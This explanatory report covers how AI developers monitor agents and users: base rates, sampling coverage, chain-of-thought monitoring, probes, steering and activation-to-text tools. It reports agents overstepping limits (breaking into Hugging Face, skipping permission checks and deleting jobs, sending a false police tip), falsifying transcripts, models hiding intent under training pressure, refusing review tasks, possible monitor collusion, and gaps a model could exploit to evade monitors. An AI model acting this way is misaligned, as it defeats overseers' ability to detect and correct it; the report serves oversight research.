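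A 5% false-alarm rate is 50 times the rate in the invented example. OpenTools reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, so 40% of flags were correct. At a 5% false-alarm rate and 98% recall, that ratio would mean about one transcript in 30 was bad. If only one in 100,000 were bad, the same auditor would catch 98 real cases in 10 million transcripts and raise about 500,000 false alarms.

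Hall and Thompson conclude that the models they tested are not practical where someone must catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. An estimate can correct for false alarms without anyone having to identify them. If an auditor flags a share q of transcripts, the share that is really bad is about:

(q − f) / (r − f)

If an auditor flags 8% of transcripts, with 98% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate, then about 3.2% of the transcripts are bad. This estimate depends on an accurate figure for the false-alarm rate. If the true rate were 6%, the answer would be 2.2%, and for misbehaviour as rare as one in 100,000, an error of that size would be far larger than the rate being estimated.

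Two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to review the logs. Hall and Thompson suspect a different prompt would have fixed this, but they kept METR's wording so they could compare the results. A developer that upgrades its monitor could run into the same problem, and would need to count a refusal as a missed check.

Developers usually test their own monitors on synthetic attacks, which are transcripts constructed to contain harmful actions. In February, Anthropic's monitor caught 91% of 187 transcripts with subtle attacks, all 37 in a simpler set from the UK's AI Security Institute, and 98% of 46 from another group of researchers. It also caught all five real transcripts that staff had edited to include an attack. Results on easy tests overstate performance on hard ones, and in Anthropic's April figures, the share of attacks caught fell well below these levels on the most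 difficult tests.

Monitors can still catch problems that pre-release testing missed. In an exercise Anthropic describes in the April update, researchers trained a model to put bugs into code only after it had worked through several sessions with the same memory file. The company's pre-release audit did not detect the model, but its monitoring caught the harmful behaviour, because a monitor examines what an agent does in use and does not need a tester to recreate the conditions that trigger the behaviour.

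### When the monitor shares the agent's faults

Many developers use their own models as monitors, so the agent and its monitor may come from the same training process. The monitor might then fail to recognise a bad habit because it has the same one. Worse, it might recognise the misbehaviour and deliberately leave it out of its report. Adding more monitors does not help if none of them understands a given type of failure, a point Manheim and Homewood made about human reviewers.

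METR saw a mild form of this when it used AI analysts to investigate the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents attacked another company's systems. Hall and Thompson quote METR's warning that GPT-5.6 Sol often "uncritically" adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reviewing. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts and spent roughly $400,000 on AI analysis. They acknowledged that they had no robust protection against AI analysts that might deceive them.

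Anthropic has checked whether its monitors and graders deliberately cover up bad behaviour. According to its April update, researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts from the most important settings. They chose a substantial minority of the transcripts at random or by other methods that did not rely on a model's scores, so a dishonest monitor could not have steered them away from those transcripts. They did not observe many important misses and saw no sign of tampering. Anthropic also ran a few small tests in which a misaligned monitor would have had a reason to overlook bad behaviour by another copy of itself, and found nothing concerning. These tests are weaker evidence, because one AI model wrote the scenarios, another did most of the grading, and Anthropic acknowledges that the tests were probably not very realistic.

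The usual response to this worry is to use several different monitors. OpenAI checks its internal transcripts with more than one monitor, including older models. How much this helps depends on whether the monitors miss different cases. Two monitors that each catch 80% of bad transcripts would together catch 96% if their misses were unrelated, but only 80% if they missed exactly the same ones. Combining them can also double the number of false alarms. Developers can measure the overlap by giving both monitors the same test transcripts and comparing what each one misses.

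A monitor that differs from the model it reviews is not always better. An older model is less likely to share a fault introduced in the latest round of training, but it may not understand what a more capable agent is doing. A model from another company offers more variety, but the developer would have to send its confidential transcripts to a competitor. Using the strongest available model alongside older ones is a reasonable compromise while most of the misbehaviour that monitors find is overt. This would be much less reassuring if models learned to hide their intentions, because the older monitors would be the most likely to miss the deception. Hall and Thompson have begun to study whether models are more lenient towards other models from the same company.

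### OpenAI's monitoring of its coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI published results from the offline system that reviews its internal coding agents. According to IT Brief Australia, the system had covered tens of millions of transcripts in five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, many of them because staff were testing the system, and OpenAI's safety and security teams reviewed them. No real conversation reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious problems such as coherent scheming, where a model works towards a hidden goal.

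OpenAI said that the monitor, GPT-5.4 Thinking, covered 99.9% of its internal coding traffic and that more severe cases went to a person within 30 minutes. If there were 20 million transcripts in total, 1,000 alerts would be one for every 20,000 transcripts. People could read all of them, which suggests that OpenAI has kept its false-alarm rate very low at this level of severity.

Nobody knows the monitor's recall for scheming, so it is unclear how reassuring the count of zero is. If there were k scheming transcripts and the monitor had recall r, the chance that it missed all of them would be (1 − r)ᵏ. With 90% recall, it would have had only a 10% chance of missing a single case, but with 10% recall, it would have had about a 35% chance of missing ten out of ten. OpenAI's result is therefore good evidence that its agents were not scheming often and openly, but much weaker evidence against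 careful scheming.

OpenAI also reported that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported on their own, and others they had not. Flagging everything employees report is a useful minimum standard, but employees mostly report what is easy to see. IT Brief Australia adds that a faster system could eventually check actions before they take effect.

### How much of its traffic Anthropic monitors

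Anthropic's coverage varies a great deal by type of traffic. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* shares its name with the company's own document, but it is a security blogger's reading of it. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) lists these sampling rates for internal use:

| Internal traffic | What the monitor receives | Share monitored |
|---|---|---|
| Output with written reasoning, from common agent software | Output only | All |
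| Output with written reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
| Consequential tool calls from common coding-agent software | Input and output | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Input and output | 0.2% |
| All other traffic | Input and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

Researchers read about 50 transcripts a week by hand, compared with about 20 in February. At 50 a week, the 581 transcripts left in the base-rate example would take them nearly 12 weeks.

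A 25% sample of calls shows the monitor more than a quarter of an agent's activity, because each sampled call includes the earlier part of the run. If an agent makes ten consequential calls, the monitor has a 94% chance of receiving at least one (1 − 0.75¹⁰). At a sampling rate of 0.2%, that chance is only 2%, and a fault would have to occur about 350 times to have an even chance of appearing in the sample.

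Anthropic's April update argues that a model willing to attack would probably do so more than once, giving the monitor more chances to catch it. If the model has n good opportunities and attacks each with probability p, the chance of exactly one attack is n·p·(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. This is highest when p = 1/n and approaches 37% as n grows. When n is large, even a model that chose p to make exactly one attack as likely as possible would therefore attack either never or at least twice about 63% of the time. The argument assumes that the decisions are roughly independent, and Anthropic makes an exception for attacks that discourage later ones, for example by changing the model's weights. Repeated attacks also help the monitor very little if they all happen in traffic it rarely samples.

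People often behave better when they know an auditor may check their work, and economists have asked whether AI agents might too. *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a theoretical model by Joshua Gans and Richard Holden in which an agent can take an unauthorised action and try to conceal it. More frequent audits deter some violations, but can also lead the agent to conceal the rest more thoroughly. Random checks therefore work only if the evidence survives, which is another reason to keep logs where the agent cannot change them. The model predicts how agents would respond to incentives, but no experiment has yet shown that deployed agents respond this way.

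Some of Anthropic's agents were outside the sample. The blogger's account describes an employee whose AI use the company neither logged nor monitored. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started sub-agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic learned of the deletion from the missing jobs. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but cannot confirm this without a record. It has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agent from skipping the checks.

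Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of frontier agents and was building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. Its earlier work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside organisations. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk evaluations, a few of them in real time, but had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. The announcement did not include new sampling rates, so the table remains the most detailed public account.

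### What outsiders can judge

Only OpenAI and Anthropic had published information about their offline monitoring, as far as the research organisation GovAI knew when it reviewed the subject. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* concludes that even their figures do not let an outsider judge the whole pipeline. Anthropic reported how often its monitors flagged synthetic attacks, but a later filter can discard a transcript that a monitor has flagged. OpenAI's comparison with employee reports means little if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour. GovAI recommends that companies:

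1. report what share of model outputs they monitor in each type of deployment;
2. report what share of synthetic attacks reach human review;
3. report what share of those the reviewers escalate;
4. report how long it takes to detect an attack;
5. make synthetic attacks resemble the attacks a real model might carry out.

Multiplying the first three figures gives a rough estimate of the share of real attacks that would lead to a response, which could be far lower than the recall a company reports for its monitor. The quality of the synthetic attacks limits the accuracy of this estimate, so GovAI's last recommendation is especially important.

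Anthropic's published sampling rates partly meet the first recommendation, but they do not add up to one share for each deployment. For the second, its April update includes a small test in which staff mixed five attack transcripts into a day's traffic. The filter, which removes 95% of the monitor's flags, kept four of the five. With so few cases, the true share of attacks it keeps could be anywhere from about 30% to nearly 100%. Anthropic also said that it regularly changes the filter without checking the effect on recall, so even a larger test could soon be out of date.

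Neither company has published figures on how often its reviewers correctly escalate an attack they receive. In a related task, Anthropic found that human reviewers sometimes dismissed its monitors' correct flags on flawed training environments as false alarms, which kept those environments in training longer. A company could measure such errors by slipping known attacks into its reviewers' ordinary workload.

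Publishing more carries some risk, since future models may train on whatever a company reveals about its monitors. Anthropic withholds the details of known weaknesses for this reason. The percentages GovAI asks for would reveal much less, and an outsider can examine the rest in private. A METR staff member has already spent three weeks trying to defeat Anthropic's pipeline and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic has fixed some of them and says none was as serious as those it already knew about.

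## Reading a model's written reasoning and internal activity

An agent's actions show what it did but often not why. Its chain of thought may give the reason in plain words, but the text can leave out or misstate what drove a choice. The model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes an input, are part of the computation itself, but people need special tools to interpret them, and these tools still produce many errors.

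OpenAI has said that its current chain-of-thought monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. The monitor was not running at the time (Henry 2026, *Unread, Not Unreadable*), so the claim rests on OpenAI's reconstruction of events.

### Why models write their steps down

A language model produces text one token at a time, and for each token the data pass once through a fixed number of layers. This limits how many steps the model can complete before it has to write something, if each step depends on the one before. For a longer calculation, it must write intermediate results in the text and read them back on later passes. For example, if one pass could handle 20 such steps, a task that needs 300 would take at least 15 passes.

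An agent attacking a company's network must track many dependent steps, so its plan will probably appear in its written reasoning, or chain of thought. Deleting a file takes a single decision, so the agent may write nothing about it. The chain of thought is therefore most useful as evidence of complicated misbehaviour. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), calls it the most informative signal that monitors currently have. Monitoring actions alone provides a minimum level of oversight and works when a harmful action is obviously incriminating.

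As models improve, they may no longer need to write out their reasoning for tasks that once required it. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. OpenAI has likewise found GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor through its written reasoning than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

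### Why the text can mislead

Even a long piece of written reasoning may not describe the computation that produced the model's answer. In the shop example, the agent might have written that it chose Dana Roth because she looked like a supplier, when it actually chose her because her name came last in the search results. That explanation would be plausible, so a monitor reading it would have no reason to object.

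Training can make a model's chain of thought less useful for monitoring. Suppose a developer lowers a model's score whenever a monitor finds bad intentions in its chain of thought. Training can then teach the model either to give up the bad behaviour or to continue it and leave it out of the text, because both raise its score. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that penalising "bad thoughts" left most of the misbehaviour in place and led models to hide their intent.

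A developer that wants to use the chain of thought as evidence therefore has to be careful about making it a target in training. That means giving up an obvious way to correct a model, since faults often appear there first. Leaving the chain of thought unscored does not fully protect it, because the same weights produce the reasoning and the final answer, and training on answers can also change how a model reasons in writing.

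Agents may also tamper with the record directly. According to Henry, METR's investigators found that agents in the Hugging Face incident had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated.

A model's written reasoning is still useful evidence. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers invest in monitoring it alongside other safety methods, while acknowledging that some misbehaviour would go unnoticed. Incriminating text is strong evidence that something is wrong, but harmless text is much weaker evidence that all is well, especially if the model could have done the task without writing out its reasoning.

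### How a probe works

A probe tests a model's activations for one property, such as whether a request is an attempted cyberattack. Building one takes three steps.

1. Collect examples. Developers run the model on inputs that people have labelled, with y = 1 for a harmful request and y = 0 for a harmless one. For each input they save the activations at a chosen layer, often near the middle of the network. These form a list of numbers, h.
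2. Fit a classifier. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and a constant b, and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

   p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Training adjusts w and b to reduce the total error over the labelled examples, where the error on each example is −[y·log p + (1 − y)·log(1 − p)]. This error grows quickly when the probe is confident and wrong. The probe flags an input if p > τ, a threshold that developers choose using examples they kept out of the training.

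This example uses three activations, though real models have thousands at each layer. If h = (2, −1, 0.5), w = (1.5, 0.5, −1) and b = −1, then w·h = 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2, and the score is σ(2 − 1) = 0.73. A threshold of 0.5 would flag this input, but 0.9 would not.

The vector w is a direction in a space with one dimension for each activation. The probe measures how far an input lies along that direction. It works if harmful and harmless inputs lie on different sides of some boundary. Developers have to try the probe to find out whether the inputs separate this way.

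A probe's score can overstate the probability that a real input is harmful when harmful inputs are rarer in use than in the training set. Suppose the developers trained the probe on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, and it gives an input a score of 0.99, which corresponds to odds of 99 to 1 in the training set. If only one real input in 100,000 is harmful, an input with that score has about a 0.1% chance of being harmful, even if the probe is perfectly calibrated on the training set. This base-rate problem is as serious for probes as for any other monitor.

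### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed public account of probes in a commercial product. They trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to recognise prompts asking for help with cyberattacks. These prompts are hard to recognise because they resemble ordinary questions from people who defend computer systems. Google DeepMind has since put probes informed by this work into versions of Gemini that the public uses.

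The researchers chose the threshold to suit a setting where attacks are rare. They minimised a weighted total of errors, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack and 25 times as much as a false alarm on a harmless security question. They then tested the probes on inputs that differed from the training data, and compared them with Gemini models instructed to classify the same prompts. The simple probe in the table applies a linear classifier to every token and averages the scores. The improved probe is the one the researchers selected for further experiments.

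| Test | Simple probe | Improved probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary short prompts | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms on harmless security questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| False alarms on very long harmless prompts | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Missed attacks in short prompts | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed attacks in very long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
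| Missed attacks spread over several turns | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |

The simple probe failed almost completely on long prompts because it averaged over all the tokens, which diluted the signal from the attack. These prompts held about 900,000 tokens, mostly harmless computer code, so a 50-token harmful request would contribute only one part in 18,000 to the average.

The improved probe looks at short stretches of text instead. For each run of ten tokens ending at position t, it computes a weighted average of the token scores vⱼ:

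v̄ₜ = Σ αⱼvⱼ / Σ αⱼ

The probe calculates the weights αⱼ from the activations, giving more influence to the tokens that matter most. Its final score is the highest v̄ₜ anywhere in the prompt, so 900,000 tokens of harmless code cannot lower it.

Taking the highest score creates the opposite danger, because a long prompt contains many harmless passages and any one of them might score highly. If each of 900,000 passages had an independent one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold, about 59% of harmless prompts would set off an alarm. One design that Kramár and colleagues tested caught every attack in the long prompts but also flagged 82% of the long harmless ones.

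Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The improved probe, trained only on short prompts, still missed about a quarter of the attacks that built up over several turns, twice the share that Gemini 2.5 Flash missed. None of the classifiers was robust against people deliberately trying to evade it.

The main argument for probes is that they add little computation, since the model already produces the activations they read. Kramár and colleagues estimate that a probe needs less than one ten-thousandth of the computation of a language model doing the same job. On their weighted measure of error, the improved probe scored 2.6%, compared with 2.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.7% for the smaller Flash Lite.

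Combining a probe with a language model worked better still. In this cascade, the probe clears prompts that score below a lower threshold, flags those above an upper one, and sends the rest to the language model. A cascade with Gemini 2.5 Flash made fewer errors than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide.

These results make a good case for using probes to screen large amounts of traffic. But with a false-alarm rate of 0.7% on ordinary prompts, a probe alone would wrongly flag 70,000 in every 10 million, far too many for people to read. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes probes in a similar role, as the first layer of the company's internal monitoring, ahead of AI reviewers and human responders.

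### What a probe cannot establish

Kramár and colleagues studied harmful requests from users, where experts could label the examples. Labelled examples of an agent's own deception are harder to get, because real cases are rare and nobody can be sure what the model intended. Developers often have to train a probe on staged examples and hope that it also detects real deception.

That hope has sometimes failed. In AISI's research on sandbagging, probes for deception at first did well on tasks where a monitor reading the model's output struggled. The probes then did worse on larger models and harder tasks, according to the forum post *Rogue AI agents*. The Gemini figures, which come from a 2025 model, may therefore be weak evidence of how well a probe would catch a current model hiding something.

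A probe can also learn the wrong property. If all the deceptive examples in its training set are about money, it may learn to detect money. Henry, who builds probes, says they detect the presence of a concept, not intent. He recalls a 2021 study of the language model BERT in which a unit seemed to represent one simple concept, but the pattern disappeared on a different dataset. In another study, researchers made a probe miss every case, but they needed either access to the probe or influence over the model's training.

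A more practical limit is that only someone who runs the model can read its activations, so a company that rents an agent over the internet cannot attach its own probe. Henry suggests that outsiders could run a smaller, openly available model on the same inputs and read that model's activations. These would show how the smaller model represents the situation, which is at best a hint about how the agent's model represents it.

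An imperfect probe, like any second monitor, is still useful if it catches cases that the transcript monitor misses. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, whom Henry quotes, argues for interpretability research on these grounds, as one layer of defence among several.

### Changing the activations to check a test

Researchers can alter activations as well as read them, which lets them check more directly whether a property matters. Henry describes how Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The company put the model in 100 scenarios designed to tempt it into harmful actions. It took none, but in more than 80% of the scenarios it said it suspected a test.

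To find out whether that suspicion explained the good behaviour, Anthropic's researchers looked for directions in the activations that seemed to represent it. Some came simply from comparing the model's activations on a sentence announcing a fictional scenario with those on a sentence announcing a real one. They then steered the model away from these directions as it worked. In its simplest form, steering replaces h with

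h′ = h − α·v

where v is the direction and α sets the strength of the change.

Steering made the model mention tests less often. With some directions, the model also began to take harmful actions in up to 8 or 9% of cases, though the rate was between 0 and 5% in most settings. Steering along random directions had neither effect, which suggests the researchers had found something related to recognising tests and had not merely disrupted the model.

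The experiment showed that the perfect score depended partly on the model recognising the scenarios as tests, but not that the model was scheming. Anthropic thought that recognising a test mostly reminded the model of its principles. Even the steered model did no worse than its predecessor, which misbehaved in about 11% of cases.

### Translating activations into text

A probe detects only what its developers trained it to detect, so an investigator who does not know what to look for needs a more open-ended tool. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes one that turns activations into ordinary English. Researchers had also learned a lot about activations from earlier tools, but the output of those tools was complicated and took expertise to interpret.

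The tool consists of two language models, as The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* explains. One receives a list of activations h and writes a description of it, z. The other receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the original numbers, producing ĥ:

h → z → ĥ

Training rewards the two models for making ĥ close to h. A vague description gives the second model too little information to do this, so the first has to learn to describe what the activations contain. Nobody has to label examples or decide in advance which concepts to look for.

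The reward does not directly require the description to be true, or to mean what a human reader would take it to mean. In principle, the two models could develop a private code in which innocent-looking phrases stood for something else. Anthropic's researchers found that the descriptions read as plausible and became more informative during training, but that some included false details, often when the general theme was right. A single description is therefore a lead to follow up, and a theme that recurs in several neighbouring positions is better evidence.

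Anthropic used the tool when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The Decoder reports that such audits found models often think far more than they express in their written reasoning. A chain-of-thought monitor cannot detect these unwritten thoughts by itself.

However, translating activations into text takes a lot of compute. A description can be a few hundred tokens long, so describing the activations at one layer for every token of a 10,000-token transcript could require generating several million tokens. Developers can do this for an investigation but not for all their traffic.

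The Jacobian lens needs less computation and lists words instead of writing sentences. A Jacobian is a table showing how small changes in one set of numbers would change another. Researchers average many Jacobians to get one calculation per layer that converts the layer's activations into the concepts they represent. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that sorts activations into clusters and mostly discards those that give poor readings. In their tests, it showed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably, but they present this as an early result.

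### From full explanation to practical monitors

Interpretability researchers once hoped to explain models completely by breaking a network into understandable parts and showing how they work together. On 3 December, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had moved towards work that could improve safety immediately or within about 18 months. Lindsey writes that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is proving feasible. Anthropic now runs monitors in production based on tools that do this translation, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

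Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific problems. The team found that most existing techniques worked poorly on large models that act as agents and reason at length, the models that most need monitoring.

Some researchers are more optimistic about the original goal. The company Goodfire claims that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Henry notes that Goodfire's figures come from preliminary audits and that its one example from a model of that size is a hand-picked slice. Understanding most neurons would also not be enough to know what a model will do, since its behaviour depends on how billions of connections work together.

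Investigators of the Hugging Face incident worked mainly from transcripts. METR could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers could not either. Henry found no mention of activations or interpretability in METR's 91-page report. Tools for reading activations are little help if the developer has kept neither the activations nor a working copy of the model.

### Will models stay readable?

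In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reported that, in AISI's testing, many of the properties that make frontier models monitorable are weakening, some faster than expected.

AISI's *Loss of Oversight* had warned of this in May, after interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, government, universities and non-profits. It identified more than 20 ways oversight could deteriorate. For example, agents might start storing their memories as lists of numbers instead of text, leaving overseers without the notes they can now read. The report concluded that oversight would probably get worse unless developers intervened, and that newer methods were not ready to replace those that might be lost.

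The experts disagreed about how far developers could prevent this. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* describes several of the disputes, and three of them bear directly on whether readable reasoning will last and what could replace it:

- **Latent reasoning.** Some designs let a model reason entirely in its internal state, without writing anything. Experts disagreed about whether these would replace today's models. If they did, monitors would lose one of their strongest sources of evidence.
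- **Control through actions.** Experts also disagreed about whether developers could prevent harm by watching actions and then blocking or undoing suspicious ones. If they can, losing the chain of thought matters less.
- **Training for openness.** Developers can train models to be honest or to explain themselves clearly. Many experts thought that, with enough effort, this could become a central part of oversight. What remained in dispute was whether a model trained this way would stay honest in real use.

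The disagreement over latent reasoning is partly about how engineering will develop, and better models could settle it within a few years. Training for openness raises a harder problem, because a model that only appeared honest would do equally well in training. Experiments would need an independent way to distinguish such a model from an honest one, such as examining activations that the training did not target.

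Taylor, giving a personal view, judged current oversight to be "pretty decent" but suspected that researchers were working under unusually easy conditions. Developers can act without settling the disputes. *Loss of Oversight* recommends that they track and report changes in how easy their models are to oversee, design systems to preserve the ability to oversee them, and invest in alternatives.

### Should developers give up capability to keep models legible?

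*Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, November 2026) argues that advances in AI capability must not reduce people's ability to scrutinise AI systems, because AI that nobody can monitor undermines accountability. A developer following this principle would turn down a more powerful design if it made the model's reasoning unreadable.

The incidents they list help explain the concern. In one, an Anthropic agent sent a false tip to a real police department. A log of actions would show the message, but not whether the agent thought it was in a simulation, had misread its instructions or meant to deceive. Each explanation would need a different remedy, and different people might be responsible. Readable reasoning would not prove which explanation is right, but investigators would have less evidence without it.

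The disadvantage of keeping models' reasoning readable depends on how much better unreadable models turn out to be. Text can pass only a little information from one step to the next. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, while 5,000 activations stored at 16 bits each take up 80,000 bits. Much of that may be redundant, but the difference shows why engineers might want models to pass on activations instead of text. A developer that kept to text would risk slower or less capable products, and would lose customers to any competitor that switched. Developers therefore have a reason to prefer a common rule to a voluntary promise.

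A common rule would need a way to measure legibility, and this may be its weakest point. If regulators judged models by how clear their reasoning looked, developers would have an incentive to train for clear-looking text, and OpenAI's 2025 result suggests that this could backfire badly. A better test would be whether a monitor can use the text to catch known misbehaviour. The rule would also have to specify who must be able to read the reasoning. Developers could show the original text to monitors and investigators and only a summary to customers, which would reduce the pressure to make the original presentable.

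Another objection is that legibility is the wrong priority. In the GPT-6 Astra system card, quoted in the commentary *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI calls the model's underlying alignment the main way to avoid harm in large external deployments and says there is no substitute for it. It treats monitoring as an addition to alignment, useful mainly for making misbehaviour visible. On this view, a well-aligned model with unreadable reasoning could be safer than a badly aligned one whose reasoning is readable.

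That may be true, but a developer would still need evidence that the model was well aligned. Claude Sonnet 4.5's perfect score shows how a behavioural test can overstate the alignment of a model that recognises the test, and tools for reading activations are not yet reliable enough to make up for that weakness. Giving up readable reasoning now would remove a working source of evidence before its replacement is ready. Accepting some loss of capability to keep that evidence is most justified for agents that can do serious or irreversible damage. For a model that only suggests recipes, the same restriction would make it less useful while preventing very little harm.

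## Detecting misuse by users

A model can work as its developer intended and still help someone commit fraud, break into a network or run a propaganda campaign. Developers therefore monitor their users as well as their models. Classifiers check individual requests and answers, other software looks for patterns across an account's history, and human investigators follow up the most serious cases. These methods work only where traffic passes through the developer's systems and the checks are running.

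### Classifiers on requests and answers

A misuse classifier scores text for one kind of harm, such as help with making a biological weapon. It can run on requests, to stop a harmful one before the model starts to answer, or on answers, where it can catch harm that the request didn't reveal and cut the answer off partway through. The developer decides whether a high score blocks the exchange or only flags it for review. Anthropic lists classifiers on prompts as one layer of protection in its Claude app, alongside training that shapes how the model responds.

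Developers use a simpler method, called hash matching, to detect known images of child sexual abuse. Software compares the fingerprint of each uploaded image with a list of fingerprints from known abuse images. This cannot find images that are not on the list, so developers use a classifier to detect those. Between January and June 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the US clearing house for such material. Hash matching accounted for 12,614 of them and the classifier for 2,018.

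Most misuse is harder to detect by matching. A fraudster's polite email to a bank customer may be identical to one the bank would send. Requests for help with cyberattacks are also easy to confuse with questions from people defending against them, as Kramár and colleagues found with Gemini.

### What a whole account reveals

Much of a harmful project is ordinary office work. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes an influence operation whose members used ChatGPT to extract usernames from text, remove hyperlinks, format data for worksheets and polish their work reports. They also asked for code to automate logins across several social media platforms. A marketing assistant might make any of these requests, so a classifier that checks them one at a time is unlikely to flag them.

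OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says the company looks for patterns in how people behave, not at isolated exchanges. One way to do this is to give each account a score that rises or falls as evidence comes in. If the signs are independent of one another, the calculation is:

odds of misuse given the signs = initial odds × L₁ × L₂ × … × Lₙ

Each L is the probability of seeing that sign in a malicious account divided by its probability in an ordinary one. Suppose, with invented figures, that one account in 10,000 belongs to an influence operation. Several signs, such as bulk comments in three languages, each appear in 50% of those accounts and 10% of ordinary ones, so each sign multiplies the odds by five. An account with one sign has about a 0.05% chance of belonging to an operation. With four signs the chance is about 6%, and with six it is about 61%.

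In practice, signs of misuse are rarely independent. An agency that runs social media accounts for foreign clients would show most of them for an innocent reason, and the formula would make it look far more suspicious than it is. A high score is therefore a good reason for a person to review the account, but weak grounds for an automatic ban.

A developer can also link accounts, for example through a shared payment card or nearly identical prompts. This helps when an operation divides its work among several people. Both methods require the developer to keep users' history for some time, which adds to the privacy problems of detailed logs.

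### Investigation, bans and sharing

Investigators can look for evidence outside the developer's platform. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an inquiry that began with AI-written social media posts promoting the International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community with an address in Israel. Investigators checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copied from work published elsewhere, some credited to the wrong author. The operators had not used ChatGPT to write the articles, so no classifier on OpenAI's traffic could have found the copied articles.

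Anthropic's investigators label each group they track a Generative Threat Group and try to estimate how much AI added to the harm. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) calls this "uplift" and considers it in terms of speed, scale and depth. To estimate it, investigators have to judge what the group could have done without AI, which nobody can observe directly.

The usual penalty is a ban. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025, or nearly 8,000 a day. People could not have investigated most of these individually. The total is also a poor measure of how much harm Anthropic prevented, because it can include users who broke the rules in minor ways or who live in a country the company does not serve.

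A banned user can open another account or switch to another company's model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that some operators use different AI models at different stages of their work, which leaves each developer with only part of the evidence. Developers therefore share indicators, such as account names and web addresses, that others can look up in their own records.

One early exchange of information involved three companies. Microsoft had reported some of the websites behind an Iranian operation known as Storm-2035. OpenAI's *Operation “STORM-2035”* (2024) describes how OpenAI then banned accounts that were writing articles and comments for the operation and shared its findings, after which Meta confirmed that a linked Instagram account had Iranian connections. Anthropic told the Associated Press (2026) that it had shared information from its recent cases with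 governments and industry partners. Sharing can also spread mistakes, since if one company wrongly suspects a user, several others may do the same.

### Two influence campaigns, from accounts to bans

On 8 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned two groups of accounts, one from Russia and the other from Iran. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* names the campaigns Dark Clark and Bogus Bylines.

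| | Dark Clark (Russia) | Bogus Bylines (Iran) |
|---|---|---|
| Main uses of ChatGPT | Internal reports to a superior, translation and editing | Improving articles, pitching them to editors, writing comments |
| Front | A research centre in Latin America | Seven fake journalists |
| Published articles found | More than 60 from the centre | Nearly 100, in about a dozen outlets |
| OpenAI's rating of its reach, from 1 to 6 | 5 | 4 for the articles, 2 for the comments |

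The Russian operators prompted ChatGPT mainly in Russian and hid their location, because OpenAI does not allow access from Russia. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) says that in most cases OpenAI did not see them using its models to produce campaign material. They mainly used the models to write reports about their own activities, which gave the investigators a list of claims to check.

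Some of the claims concerned the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a platform for research on India's relations with Latin America. The operators appeared to run it through an invented person called Mia Clark. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the center's local employees apparently had no idea who they were working for and did their research in good faith. Much of what the center published was their original work, which a search for AI-written text would not have found.

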